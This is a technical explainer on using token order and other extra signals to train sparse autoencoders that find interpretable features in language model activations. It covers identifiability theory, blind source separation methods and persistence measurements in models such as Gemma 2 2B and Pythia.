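# Using temporal structure and other extra signals to find interpretable features in neural network activations

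## How sparse autoencoders find features, and what an extra signal adds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one to break each activation into a few parts that a person can name. An activation here is the vector of numbers that one layer of a language model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model that many of these studies use, the vector has 2,304 entries. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, which expresses data as sums of a few elements from a large learned set. Most SAEs learn from one activation at a time. Newer work also gives them information from outside that activation, mainly the order of tokens in a text, in the hope of finding better features.

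Individual neurons are often hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features need directions that overlap with others. A readout along one feature's direction then picks up part of every overlapping feature on the same token. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once.

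A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features on perpendicular directions, both rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again. Whether the cause is superposition or rotation, researchers need to look for directions in activation space rather than individual neurons.

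### The linear model and the autoencoder

The usual assumption about those directions is a linear one:

x = Dz + noise

Here x is the activation. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present on this token, with nearly all of its entries zero. Researchers see only x. Since D has more columns than rows, infinitely many choices of z give the same x, so the problem is solvable only by assuming that z is sparse. Whether sparsity also determines D is a separate question, known as identifiability.

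An SAE estimates directions and strengths together. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and adds a bias, which gives each latent a provisional value:

a = Ex + e

An activation rule then sets most of these values to zero. The simplest rule, ReLU, removes the negative ones. The surviving values form the sparse code f, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

x̂ = Wf + b

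Column i of W is the decoder direction of latent i. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases until x̂ is close to x. Researchers hope that the columns of W will then match the columns of D, but the procedure never compares the two. Dictionary sizes vary widely. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained versions with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

This worked example uses an arrangement that Shi and colleagues analyse, with three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Suppose the SAE has already found the three directions, its encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. If feature 2 is present with strength 2 and noise adds 0.1 to the first coordinate, then x = (−0.90, 1.73).

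| Latent | Decoder direction | Provisional value | After ReLU | Part of x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −0.90 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 1.95 | 1.95 | (−0.98, 1.69) |
| 3 | (−0.50, −0.87) | −1.05 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The interference on latents 1 and 3 is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero, and the one remaining latent reconstructs the activation with a squared error of 0.0075. Encoding is harder when two features are active at once. With feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, the activation is (1.50, 0.87) and the provisional values are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The code misses feature 2, and its value for feature 1 is too low. Real SAEs can reduce this problem because the encoder weights don't have to match the decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues found that when latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder weights tilt away from each other, which reduces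 the interference between them.

Reconstruction alone would let every latent fire a little, so training also needs pressure towards sparsity. The classic form adds a penalty on the sum of the latent values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The penalty also pulls down the value of every active latent. With λ = 0.1 in the example above, the loss is lowest when latent 2 is 1.90 instead of 1.95. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero.

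TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, even when a token's activation contains little. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × K largest values across all the tokens. With 4,096 tokens and K = 32, both settings from their experiments, it keeps 131,072 values. This fixes the average number of active latents per token, L0, but lets individual tokens differ widely: some activated one latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. JumpReLU, the main alternative, learns a separate threshold for each latent. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose it for their public SAEs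 on the Qwen3 models, but most of the methods that use token order build on BatchTopK.

In large dictionaries, many latents also stop firing during training, and a latent that never fires receives no correction and stays dead. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. Their remedy, the AuxK loss, trains the dead latents closest to firing to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This term is added to the total loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. Together with better encoder initialization, it kept the share of dead latents at 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once.

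### The nested loss of the Matryoshka SAE

None of this gives a dictionary any order, and a broad latent competes with narrow ones on equal terms. In a large dictionary the narrow ones tend to win. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a latent for punctuation marks that breaks up into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, so that no latent for punctuation in general remains. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, works against this with a change to the loss. It fixes a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full dictionary, rebuilds the activation once for each size with only the first m latents, and adds up the errors:

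loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂(first m latents)‖² + α · AuxK

The first block of latents appears in every term of the sum, and the first term uses only that block to reconstruct the activations. This favours general latents. For example, suppose there are 100 punctuation tokens, split equally among four kinds, and each activation is the sum of a unit vector for "punctuation" and a perpendicular unit vector for the kind. The total squared length is 200. If the first block has room for only one latent, a latent that fires on all 100 tokens along the punctuation direction reduces the squared error by 100. A latent that fires only on commas reduces it by just 50, even if it reconstructs those 25 activations perfectly. The comma latent is worth adding in a later block, once the general one is in place.

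Nesting makes reconstruction slightly worse at the same sparsity, but it reduced feature absorption on both synthetic data and Gemma 2 2B. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that two training runs can still produce different sets of useful latents. Several later methods nevertheless borrow the privileged first block to hold features that should persist through a text.

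### Tokens in isolation

The Matryoshka loss, like the other losses described so far, treats each activation separately. Standard training also destroys the order of the text. Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages, took 250 activations from each, and shuffled them, so that each batch of 8,192 activations came from many different passages. Activations from neighbouring tokens would rarely appear in the same batch, and the loss would not relate them to each other if they did.

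*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that the SAE training objective assumes the code at one position carries no information about the code at the next. The objective is a sum of separate terms, one per token, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising a product of probabilities, one per token. The assumption is false for ordinary prose, since a paragraph about plant biology remains about plant biology for many tokens. A language model computes each activation from all the preceding tokens, so the activation may well contain the topic, but nothing in the objective favours a latent that follows the topic over one that follows the word.

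Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the shallowness of many published latents to this. Their example is latent 11795 in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". A search of a public Matryoshka SAE for the same model found nearly sixty more latents that fire on the word "the". They think these shallow latents are more likely a fault of the extraction method than a sign that language models contain little beyond such surface patterns.

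The list illustrates the complaint vividly but is weak evidence for it. Its latent numbers run past 32,000, so the latents for "the" make up less than 0.2% of that dictionary. Some of them may also be less trivial than they look. Bricken and colleagues discuss a latent that fires on "the" specifically in machine-learning text, which combines a word with a topic. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a random sample of 1,000 latents from a BatchTopK SAE on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. It counts a latent as high-level if at least six of ten passages that activated it strongly shared a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Only 17.2% met this criterion. The rest may not all be surface detectors, because they include latents with no consistent pattern, but the figure does support the claim that ordinary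 training yields few latents for meaning.

### What counts as an extra signal

An extra signal is any information used in training besides the single activation being reconstructed. Token order is the easiest to get, since every text has it and it needs no annotation. Labels and paired inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one known respect, take more work to produce but specify more precisely what to look for. Any of these signals can enter the procedure in four places.

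The most direct place to add an extra signal is the loss. The Temporal SAE (T-SAE) of Bhalla and colleagues keeps the ordinary encoder and decoder but adds a loss term that encourages the first block of latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. Once trained, it processes one activation at a time, like an ordinary SAE.

Other methods change the architecture and leave the objective close to plain reconstruction. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces the Persistent SAE, in which each latent carries its value forward from token to token at its own learned rate, so training needs unbroken stretches of 256 tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis (Lubana and colleagues) uses attention over earlier activations to predict part of the current one, and represents the rest with a sparse code. Both methods need the preceding text during use as well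 as training.

The choice of training pairs substantially affects which features a dictionary favours, even when the formula for the loss stays the same. Bhalla and colleagues load activations in adjacent pairs and then shuffle the pairs. When they instead paired each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 positions back, simple classifiers trained on the latents became 0.11 better at identifying which passage a token came from and 0.10 worse at identifying its part of speech.

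Lastly, the signal can enter through what the autoencoder reconstructs. Wang and colleagues average the activations over a span of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. In one variant, the code for a span has to predict the average of the neighbouring span. A method can use more than one of the four places, as T-SAE does by depending on both its loss and its pairs.

Some common SAE components can be mistaken for extra signals. AuxK is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the error left over when the SAE reconstructs an activation. This brings the latents back into use but adds no information from outside that activation. T-SAE and the span-based SAEs use AuxK alongside their extra signals. The Matryoshka loss also adds no outside information, only further requirements on how the SAE reconstructs the same activation. BatchTopK shares a budget of active latents across the tokens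 in a batch, but it allocates that budget only by the size of the latents' activations and ignores the tokens' positions in the text.

### Recovery and absorption

The case for extra signals depends on whether they help SAEs recover the network's true features, so that the learned latents match those features in direction and in when they fire. Neither good reconstruction nor readable descriptions are enough to show this. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, yet reveal no structure. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The first test of an extra signal is therefore whether it brings the dictionary closer to the true features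 or only makes the latents smoother and easier to label.

Absorption arises when a specific feature never occurs without a more general one, and the pressure towards sparsity favours a single latent that covers both over two separate latents. This pressure applies to each token separately, so a signal about neighbouring tokens could improve recovery in other respects and leave that pressure unchanged. A gain in recovery therefore does not by itself show that a method has eliminated absorption.

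## When sparsity is not enough to determine the features

Sparsity rules out most of the combinations of feature directions D and strengths z that fit the same activations. Mathematicians have proved conditions under which only one combination remains, up to the order and scale of the features. The proofs assume that features appear in varied combinations, but related concepts in a text often do not. The order of tokens can supply part of the missing information, but only under further conditions.

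### When codes and dictionaries are unique

When the dictionary is known, whether an activation can have two different sparse codes depends on the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. By a theorem of Donoho and Elad, which appears in PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution*, every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features exactly when k < spark/2. If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would give a linear dependence among at most 2k columns, so the spark would be at most 2k.

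The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier worked example have spark 3, because any two are independent but all three add up to zero. So only codes with a single active feature are certain to be unique. The activation (1.50, 0.87) was made from feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1, but it also equals feature 1 at strength 1 plus feature 3 at strength -1, or feature 2 at strength -1 plus feature 3 at strength -2. A ReLU SAE doesn't allow negative strengths, which happens to exclude both alternatives here.

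In high dimensions, exact ties are rare. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the condition can hold with up to 1,152 active features per token, far more than SAEs normally use. But the condition excludes only exact ties. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, yet a little noise is enough to make one look like the other.

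When the dictionary is unknown, the data must also be varied enough. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that if the spark condition holds and the data include k + 1 random samples of every possible combination of k features, then with probability one, any dictionary that reproduces the data with k features per sample is the original, up to reordering and rescaling. The case k = 2 shows roughly why. Samples that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and samples that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. Any other dictionary must reproduce both planes, and the line where they meet is the direction of feature 1.

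No corpus comes close to meeting this requirement, because 4,096 features with 40 active at a time have about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible combinations. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and Garfinkle and Hillar replaced it with a much weaker one. Each feature must be the only one shared by all the combinations that contain it. If nine features fill a 3 × 3 grid, for example, the three rows and three columns are enough combinations, because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. Their theorem also tolerates noise, and the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise. It still needs many samples of each combination, 1,014 in total for this small grid.

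An oversized dictionary weakens the guarantee. In the grid example, the theorem guarantees one fewer true direction for each latent beyond the ninth, so with 12 latents it guarantees only six of the nine. This matters for SAEs because nobody knows how many features a language model has.

Parent and child features violate even the weaker condition. If "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, all combinations that contain "labrador" also share "dog". The data therefore show that the direction for "labrador" lies in the plane spanned by the two features, but not which direction in that plane it is. A dictionary that replaces "labrador" with the direction "dog plus labrador" fits equally well and often needs fewer active latents.

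A uniqueness theorem describes the best possible solution, but gradient descent may not reach it. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs on data generated from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time. Such directions satisfy the spark condition with high probability, but a plain SAE reached an average similarity of only 0.48 with the true directions. An ordered variant, which extends the Matryoshka idea to single latents, reached 0.81 and also reconstructed the data better. In another synthetic test the ordered variant was no more consistent than the baselines, so the size of its advantage depends on the set-up.

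### Composed features

A toy model with two colours and two shapes shows how co-occurrence makes the sparsity penalty favour the wrong features. Each data point is a coloured shape, such as a red circle. A small network with two hidden dimensions stores the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. An SAE with four latents can naturally learn either the four true features or four composed features on the diagonals, one for each pair of colour and shape.

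| Data point | Cost with true features | Cost with composed features |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle, both strengths 1 | 2 latents, penalty 2.00 | 1 latent, penalty 1.41 |
| Red alone, strength 1 | 1 latent, penalty 1.00 | 2 latents, penalty 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point perfectly, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower loss. If colours and shapes always occur together, the composed features need fewer active latents, and the sum of their values is smaller. If all features are equally strong, the true features have the lower penalty only if more than about 59% of the points contain a single feature.

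In experiments with this toy model, SAEs mostly learned the composed directions, as expected, even when the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. When three quarters of the points contained only one feature, SAEs found the true directions more often, but still not reliably. At that share, the penalty in the table is lower for the true features than for the composed ones, so some of these runs probably failed to reach the optimum.

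The SAE has arguably made no mistake. If every point contains a colour and a shape of equal strength, four features on the diagonals, one active at a time, could have produced exactly the same data. Calling colour and shape the true features requires knowing how the data arose, and the SAE does not receive that information. For the same reason, another penalty on the same activations may achieve nothing. In the toy model, penalising similar decoder directions did not help, because the colour-and-shape dictionary and the diagonal one both consist of two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. The angles are the same in both, so this penalty does not favour either one.

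### What theorems about SAEs add

The toy model has a special geometry, but a similar pressure acts on any dictionary. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that every local optimum of the classic objective (squared error plus a penalty on the sum of latent values) must satisfy. One of these conditions limits the cosine between the decoder directions of two latents. To find the limits, we take the values of latent 2 on all tokens where latent 1 is off, subtract latent 2's overall mean, and divide by the size of the lowest value that latent 2 reaches after the subtraction. The negative of the cosine must lie within the range of the resulting numbers.

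For independent features that are usually off, the range runs from −1 to 1, so any angle between the directions is stable. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, which shrinks the range for this pair to the single number −1. For the pair to be stable, the cosine would have to be 1, so the two latents would have to point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a parent and its child as separate latents that each fire whenever their feature occurs, regardless of how the network represents those features. Dorrell traces feature absorption to this condition.

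To test the condition, Dorrell examined about 3,700 sufficiently active latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. None of the 14 million pairs violated the condition on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Because the training objective would remove parent–child pairs, their absence from a dictionary is no evidence that the network lacks them. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the derivation assumes a perfect encoder and the classic penalty, not TopK or related methods.

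A larger dictionary does not solve the problem. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, one optimal solution gives each data point its own latent, though points on the same ray from the decoder bias can share one. In the toy model, an SAE with eight latents could therefore minimise the penalty by learning the four true features and the four composed ones. It would have a latent for "red", but that latent would be inactive on every red circle because the "red circle" latent would be active instead.

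Features that occur independently can also be hard to recover if too many are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE with no biases or penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. If two features point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, only 0.2 remains in the activation, and the optimal SAE returns strengths of 0.2 and 0. In another example, three features at 120 degrees to each other have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

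The SAE causes only part of that error. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation, and no method could determine from this activation alone that all three features were present. The simplified encoder then loses the second feature as well. Cui and colleagues prove that, if no two directions have a positive overlap and the SAE has as many latents as there are features, the optimum is unique and correct in the limit where features are almost always absent and hardly any token contains two. Real SAEs with dozens of active latents are far from that limit, although overlaps in thousands of dimensions can be much smaller than in these examples.

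Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, examine whether two training runs must agree, not whether they find the true features. They prove that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee agreement, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs.

Their positive result requires nearly perpendicular directions among latents that are active on the same token or on either of two tokens. More precisely, decoding a code over these latents must multiply its squared length by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For example, δ is 0.6 for two unit directions with cosine 0.6. If reconstruction is also good and the codes are varied enough, the two runs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes. The codes are varied enough only if, for each latent, some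 pairs of tokens share that latent and no other. A child feature cannot meet this condition, because any two tokens that share it also share its parent.

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed negative latent values, added a penalty that pushes jointly active directions apart, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. With all three changes, the similarity between the dictionaries of two runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999 on noiseless synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Part of this gain arose because strengths in the data could be negative, which put an ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

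The results on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, were less clear. The similarity between runs was 0.81 for TopK, 0.87 with negative values allowed, and 0.80 with all three changes. Agreement between the sets of active latents was 0.40, 0.63 and 0.38, respectively. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed least. Even full agreement would not show that the SAE had recovered the true features, since it could learn the same four composed features on every run.

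### How time breaks the tie

All these results treat the activations as an unordered collection. Suppose instead that they form a sequence x(t) = A s(t), where the columns of A are the feature directions and s(t) holds the feature strengths at token t. These strengths are called sources in the signal separation literature. Assume that A is square and invertible, that each source has mean zero and variance one, and that different sources are uncorrelated, both on the same token and on neighbouring ones. Let ρᵢ be the autocorrelation of source i, which is its correlation with its own value one token later.

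The activations give two covariance matrices, one for the same token and one for neighbours:

C₀ = E[x(t) x(t)ᵀ] = A Aᵀ

C₁ = E[x(t+1) x(t)ᵀ] = A diag(ρ) Aᵀ

C₀ alone cannot determine A, because A and AQ give the same C₀ for any rotation Q. Combining the two matrices removes this freedom:

C₁ C₀⁻¹ = A diag(ρ) Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A diag(ρ) A⁻¹

The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition of a matrix that we can estimate from the activations. The eigenvectors are the feature directions, and the eigenvalues are the autocorrelations. If the eigenvalues all differ, the directions are unique up to order and scale, without any assumption of sparsity.

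For example, let the directions be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with autocorrelations 0.9 and 0.1. Then C₀ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]], C₁ = [[0.936, 0.048], [0.048, 0.064]], and

C₁ C₀⁻¹ = [[0.9, −0.6], [0, 0.1]]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (0.9, 0), and multiplying it by (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.06, 0.08), so both feature directions are eigenvectors. Principal component analysis, which uses only C₀, finds (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), neither of which is a feature direction. If both autocorrelations were 0.5, C₁ C₀⁻¹ would be 0.5 times the identity matrix. Every direction would be an eigenvector, so the order of the tokens would provide no information about the features at this lag.

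Signal-processing researchers have used this idea since 1990, when Tong, Soon, Huang and Liu published AMUSE, the Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction. AMUSE first rescales the data so that C₀ becomes the identity, then uses the eigenvectors of the lagged covariance to find the remaining rotation (Pan, Matilainen and colleagues, 2021, *A review of second‐order blind identification methods*). In *AMUSE {JADE}*, which documents an R implementation, Nordhausen warns that the choice of lag has a "huge effect" on performance.

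When autocorrelations are nearly equal, small estimation errors can cause large errors in the estimated directions. *Blind Source Separation*, a 2016 tutorial, warns that separating sources with similar spectra is possible in theory but unreliable in practice. Suppose that in the example above, an estimation error adds 0.002 to the lower-left entry of C₁ C₀⁻¹. This turns the first estimated direction by about 0.14 degrees if the autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.1, but by 14 degrees if they are 0.50 and 0.49.

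Using several lags helps separate features that look alike at one lag. A topic and a grammatical construction, for example, might look alike from one token to the next but differ clearly over twenty tokens. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (2014) describes how SOBI (Second-Order Blind Identification, 1997) looks for one set of directions that fits the covariances at many lags at once. *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) explains that two sources remain inseparable only if their autocovariances match at every lag in use. Choosing the lags is a matter of judgement, and Pan and colleagues find no theoretical basis for the common choice of 1 to 12. A better algorithm cannot make up for uninformative lags. According to *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026), the statistics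 in use determine which sources are separable, and the algorithm mainly affects accuracy on finite data.

Parent and child features are correlated, which violates the assumptions of AMUSE and SOBI. For example, if a parent persists over many tokens and its child appears at random on half of them, both at strength 1, then the child's strength equals half the parent's strength plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the parent and uncorrelated across tokens. The eigenvectors of C₁ C₀⁻¹ correspond to the parent's strength and this remainder. One eigenvector is exactly the child's direction, but the other is the parent's direction plus half the child's. The temporal structure therefore determines a single answer, but it is wrong for the parent. With parent (1, 0) and child (0.6, 0.8), the second eigenvector is (1.3, 0.4), about 17 degrees from the true parent.

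### Slow features and nonlinear mixtures

Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced in 2002, reaches almost the same place from a different starting point. It looks for outputs that change as little as possible from one moment to the next. To exclude constant outputs, it requires each one to have variance one and to be uncorrelated with the others. For an output y with autocorrelation ρ,

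E[(y(t+1) − y(t))²] = 2 − 2ρ

so the slowest output is the one with the highest autocorrelation. In the example above, the two sources score 0.2 and 1.8. A uncorrelated sources' mixture with weights cos α and sin α has autocorrelation 0.9 cos² α + 0.1 sin² α, which always lies between the two, so the slowest output is the first source alone. The linear version of slow feature analysis therefore finds the same sources as AMUSE at lag 1 and ranks them by slowness. Like AMUSE, it cannot separate sources that are equally slow.

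If the activations are an unknown nonlinear function of the sources, covariances are no longer enough to recover the sources. Assuming that the sources are independent does not help either, because infinitely many nonlinear transformations turn the same data into independent components. Later work restored uniqueness by using an extra signal u, such as the time, the previous observation or a label.

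Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed time-contrastive learning in 2016. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each observation comes from. To do this, the network must learn how the distribution of the underlying sources changes between segments. If the sources are independent within each segment, their distributions belong to a suitable exponential family, and the changes are varied enough, the last hidden layer recovers a fixed function of each source, up to a linear transformation. For sources whose variance changes, this function may be the square, which loses the sign. Separating n sources requires at least n + 1 segments, and the sources' variances must not all rise and fall together.

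Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended the approach to other extra signals in 2019. Their network learns to distinguish real pairs of observation and signal from pairs in which the signal comes from a random other observation. The sources must be conditionally independent given the signal u, meaning that once u is known, one source gives no further information about another. The signal must also affect the sources in enough different ways. For n sources, the theorem requires 2n + 1 values of u whose effects on the source distributions are linearly independent in a sense the paper defines. A yes-or-no label has only two values, far too few when there are many sources, although it may still help to find a single direction.

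In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues obtained similar guarantees for variational autoencoders, a family of generative models, and allowed noise in the observations. If u changes both the mean and the variance of each source, these guarantees also require 2n + 1 sufficiently different values of u.

In the same year, Klindt and colleagues used a different temporal pattern. They found that in natural videos, properties such as an object's position usually change little between frames but occasionally change a lot. They proved that if each source changes this way independently of the others, the sources' directions and scales are determined up to order and sign. This can separate sources with equal autocorrelations. If only one of two sources changes at a time, both coordinates in a rotated pair would change at every step, so the changes would no longer be sparse. In text, a switch of topic that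 leaves the sentence's grammar unaffected would be a sparse change of this kind.

These theorems do not transfer directly to words in a text. Conditional independence is the hardest condition to meet, since "labrador" and "dog" remain dependent even given the position in the text or the previous token. An extra signal that showed exactly when "dog" is present would remove this dependence, but it would already have identified the parent feature, "dog".

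### More features than dimensions

The theorems also usually assume that there are no more sources than dimensions, which superposition violates. For the layer of 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, C₁ C₀⁻¹ is a 512 × 512 matrix, so it has at most 512 linearly independent eigenvectors, no matter how many features the layer represents.

The eigenvectors need not even be a subset of the true directions. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, if the sources are uncorrelated with variance one and autocorrelations 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then C₁ C₀⁻¹ has eigenvalues 0.73 and 0.27, with eigenvectors at −15 and 75 degrees. The features lie along lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, so both eigenvectors are mixtures of features, and neither eigenvalue is the autocorrelation of any feature.

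Under the spark condition, different sparse codes give different activations even in an overcomplete dictionary, so the mixture is reversible for the codes that actually occur. But the nonlinear theorems usually assume that the sources have a probability density over all n dimensions. Codes with exact zeros have no such density because they lie in lower-dimensional subspaces, so the proofs need further work before they apply to these codes.

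SOBIUM is an overcomplete version of SOBI, and *Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (2016) describes the idea behind it. The covariance at each lag is a weighted sum of one simple matrix per feature, and only the weights change from lag to lag. With enough lags and not too many features, these matrices can be uniquely determined even when the features outnumber the dimensions. SOBIUM still needs uncorrelated sources, and it recovers only the feature directions. An overcomplete A has no inverse, so the strengths on each token would again have to come from a sparse code.

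## How much structure over time language model activations contain

Token order can help identify features only if the features last for different lengths of time. Some of each activation almost certainly carries over to the next, and three groups have measured how much carries over and in what form.

### Activations and their context

Lubana and colleagues took passages from the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They first measured how much the activations at a given position vary from text to text. After scaling every activation to length one, they estimated

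d(t) = 1 / E[(x(t) · x′(t))²]

where x(t) and x′(t) are the activations at position t in two different texts. If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, two of them coincide with probability 1/k, so d equals k. This intrinsic dimension rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, so that every position had the same mixture of early and late tokens, it stayed nearly constant.

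They interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per activation, but it may partly come from texts beginning alike and then diverging. If every activation contained just one of 100 perpendicular features, d would be 100, even though one active latent per token would be enough.

The second measurement was the cosine similarity between an activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens before it. The similarity at a given lag depended on the position in the text, so no single autocorrelation curve describes a whole passage.

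Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the preceding ones. With 500 tokens of context, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance. Some of this would occur even if the activations were unrelated. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 500 unrelated activations would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly over all dimensions, and more if it were concentrated in a few. The projection also uses the current activation to choose the weights on the earlier ones, so the 80% is an upper limit on what a weighted sum of them could have predicted in advance.

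Checking whether features differ in how long they last requires measurements along individual directions, because similarity between whole activations can't show this. In the earlier two-feature example, the trace of C₁ divided by the trace of C₀ is the average autocorrelation of the two sources. This average is 0.5 whether the autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.1 or both 0.5, but the sources are separable only in the first case.

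### Persistence along individual directions

Luo and colleagues made such measurements with ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which they trained on shuffled single tokens from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with an average of about 20 active per token. For latent j with unit decoder direction dⱼ, let pⱼ(t) = dⱼ · x(t) be the projection of the activation at token t onto that direction. The empirical persistence at lag τ is

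Rⱼ(τ) = (E[pⱼ(t+τ) | latent j active at t] − E[pⱼ]) / (E[pⱼ(t) | latent j active at t] − E[pⱼ])

The denominator is how far the projection rises above its average when the latent is active, and the numerator is how much of that rise remains τ tokens later. For example, suppose the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the latent is active, and 2 sixteen tokens later. Then Rⱼ(16) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. A value of 1 means the whole rise remains, and 0 means the projection is back to its average.

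Some persistence would occur even in text without an overall topic, because the words within a sentence are related. To estimate how much, Luo and colleagues built control texts by joining whole sentences from different documents, with no two adjacent sentences from the same document.

In both models and with both kinds of SAE, median persistence fell much more slowly in natural documents than in the control. In natural documents it was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag tested, while in the control it reached roughly zero well before that. The researchers fitted a power law, τ^(−β), where τ is the lag, and found β ≈ 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. A tenfold increase in lag therefore roughly halves persistence in natural text but reduces it to about an eighth in the control.

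The rates also differed considerably between latents, which is encouraging for methods that separate features by timescale. But the measure tracks a direction, so other features with overlapping directions can contribute to it. For example, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text might appear persistent because its direction overlaps with the direction for machine learning in general. The control also doesn't show whether the model maintains a topic internally or responds afresh each time the text mentions it, because only the natural documents repeat their subject.

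In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether earlier latents help to reconstruct later activations. They kept the trained SAE fixed and added a correction from τ tokens earlier:

x̂(t) + Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(t−τ) dⱼ

Each latent has one weight wⱼ per lag and can contribute only along its own direction. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 natural documents and measured the error on 100 others. At a lag of one token, the correction removed 0.89% of the reconstruction error for the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia and 0.61% for the Matryoshka SAE. At 32 tokens, it removed 0.22% and 0.13%. On Gemma, it removed about 0.40% of the error for both SAEs at one token and 0.02% at 16.

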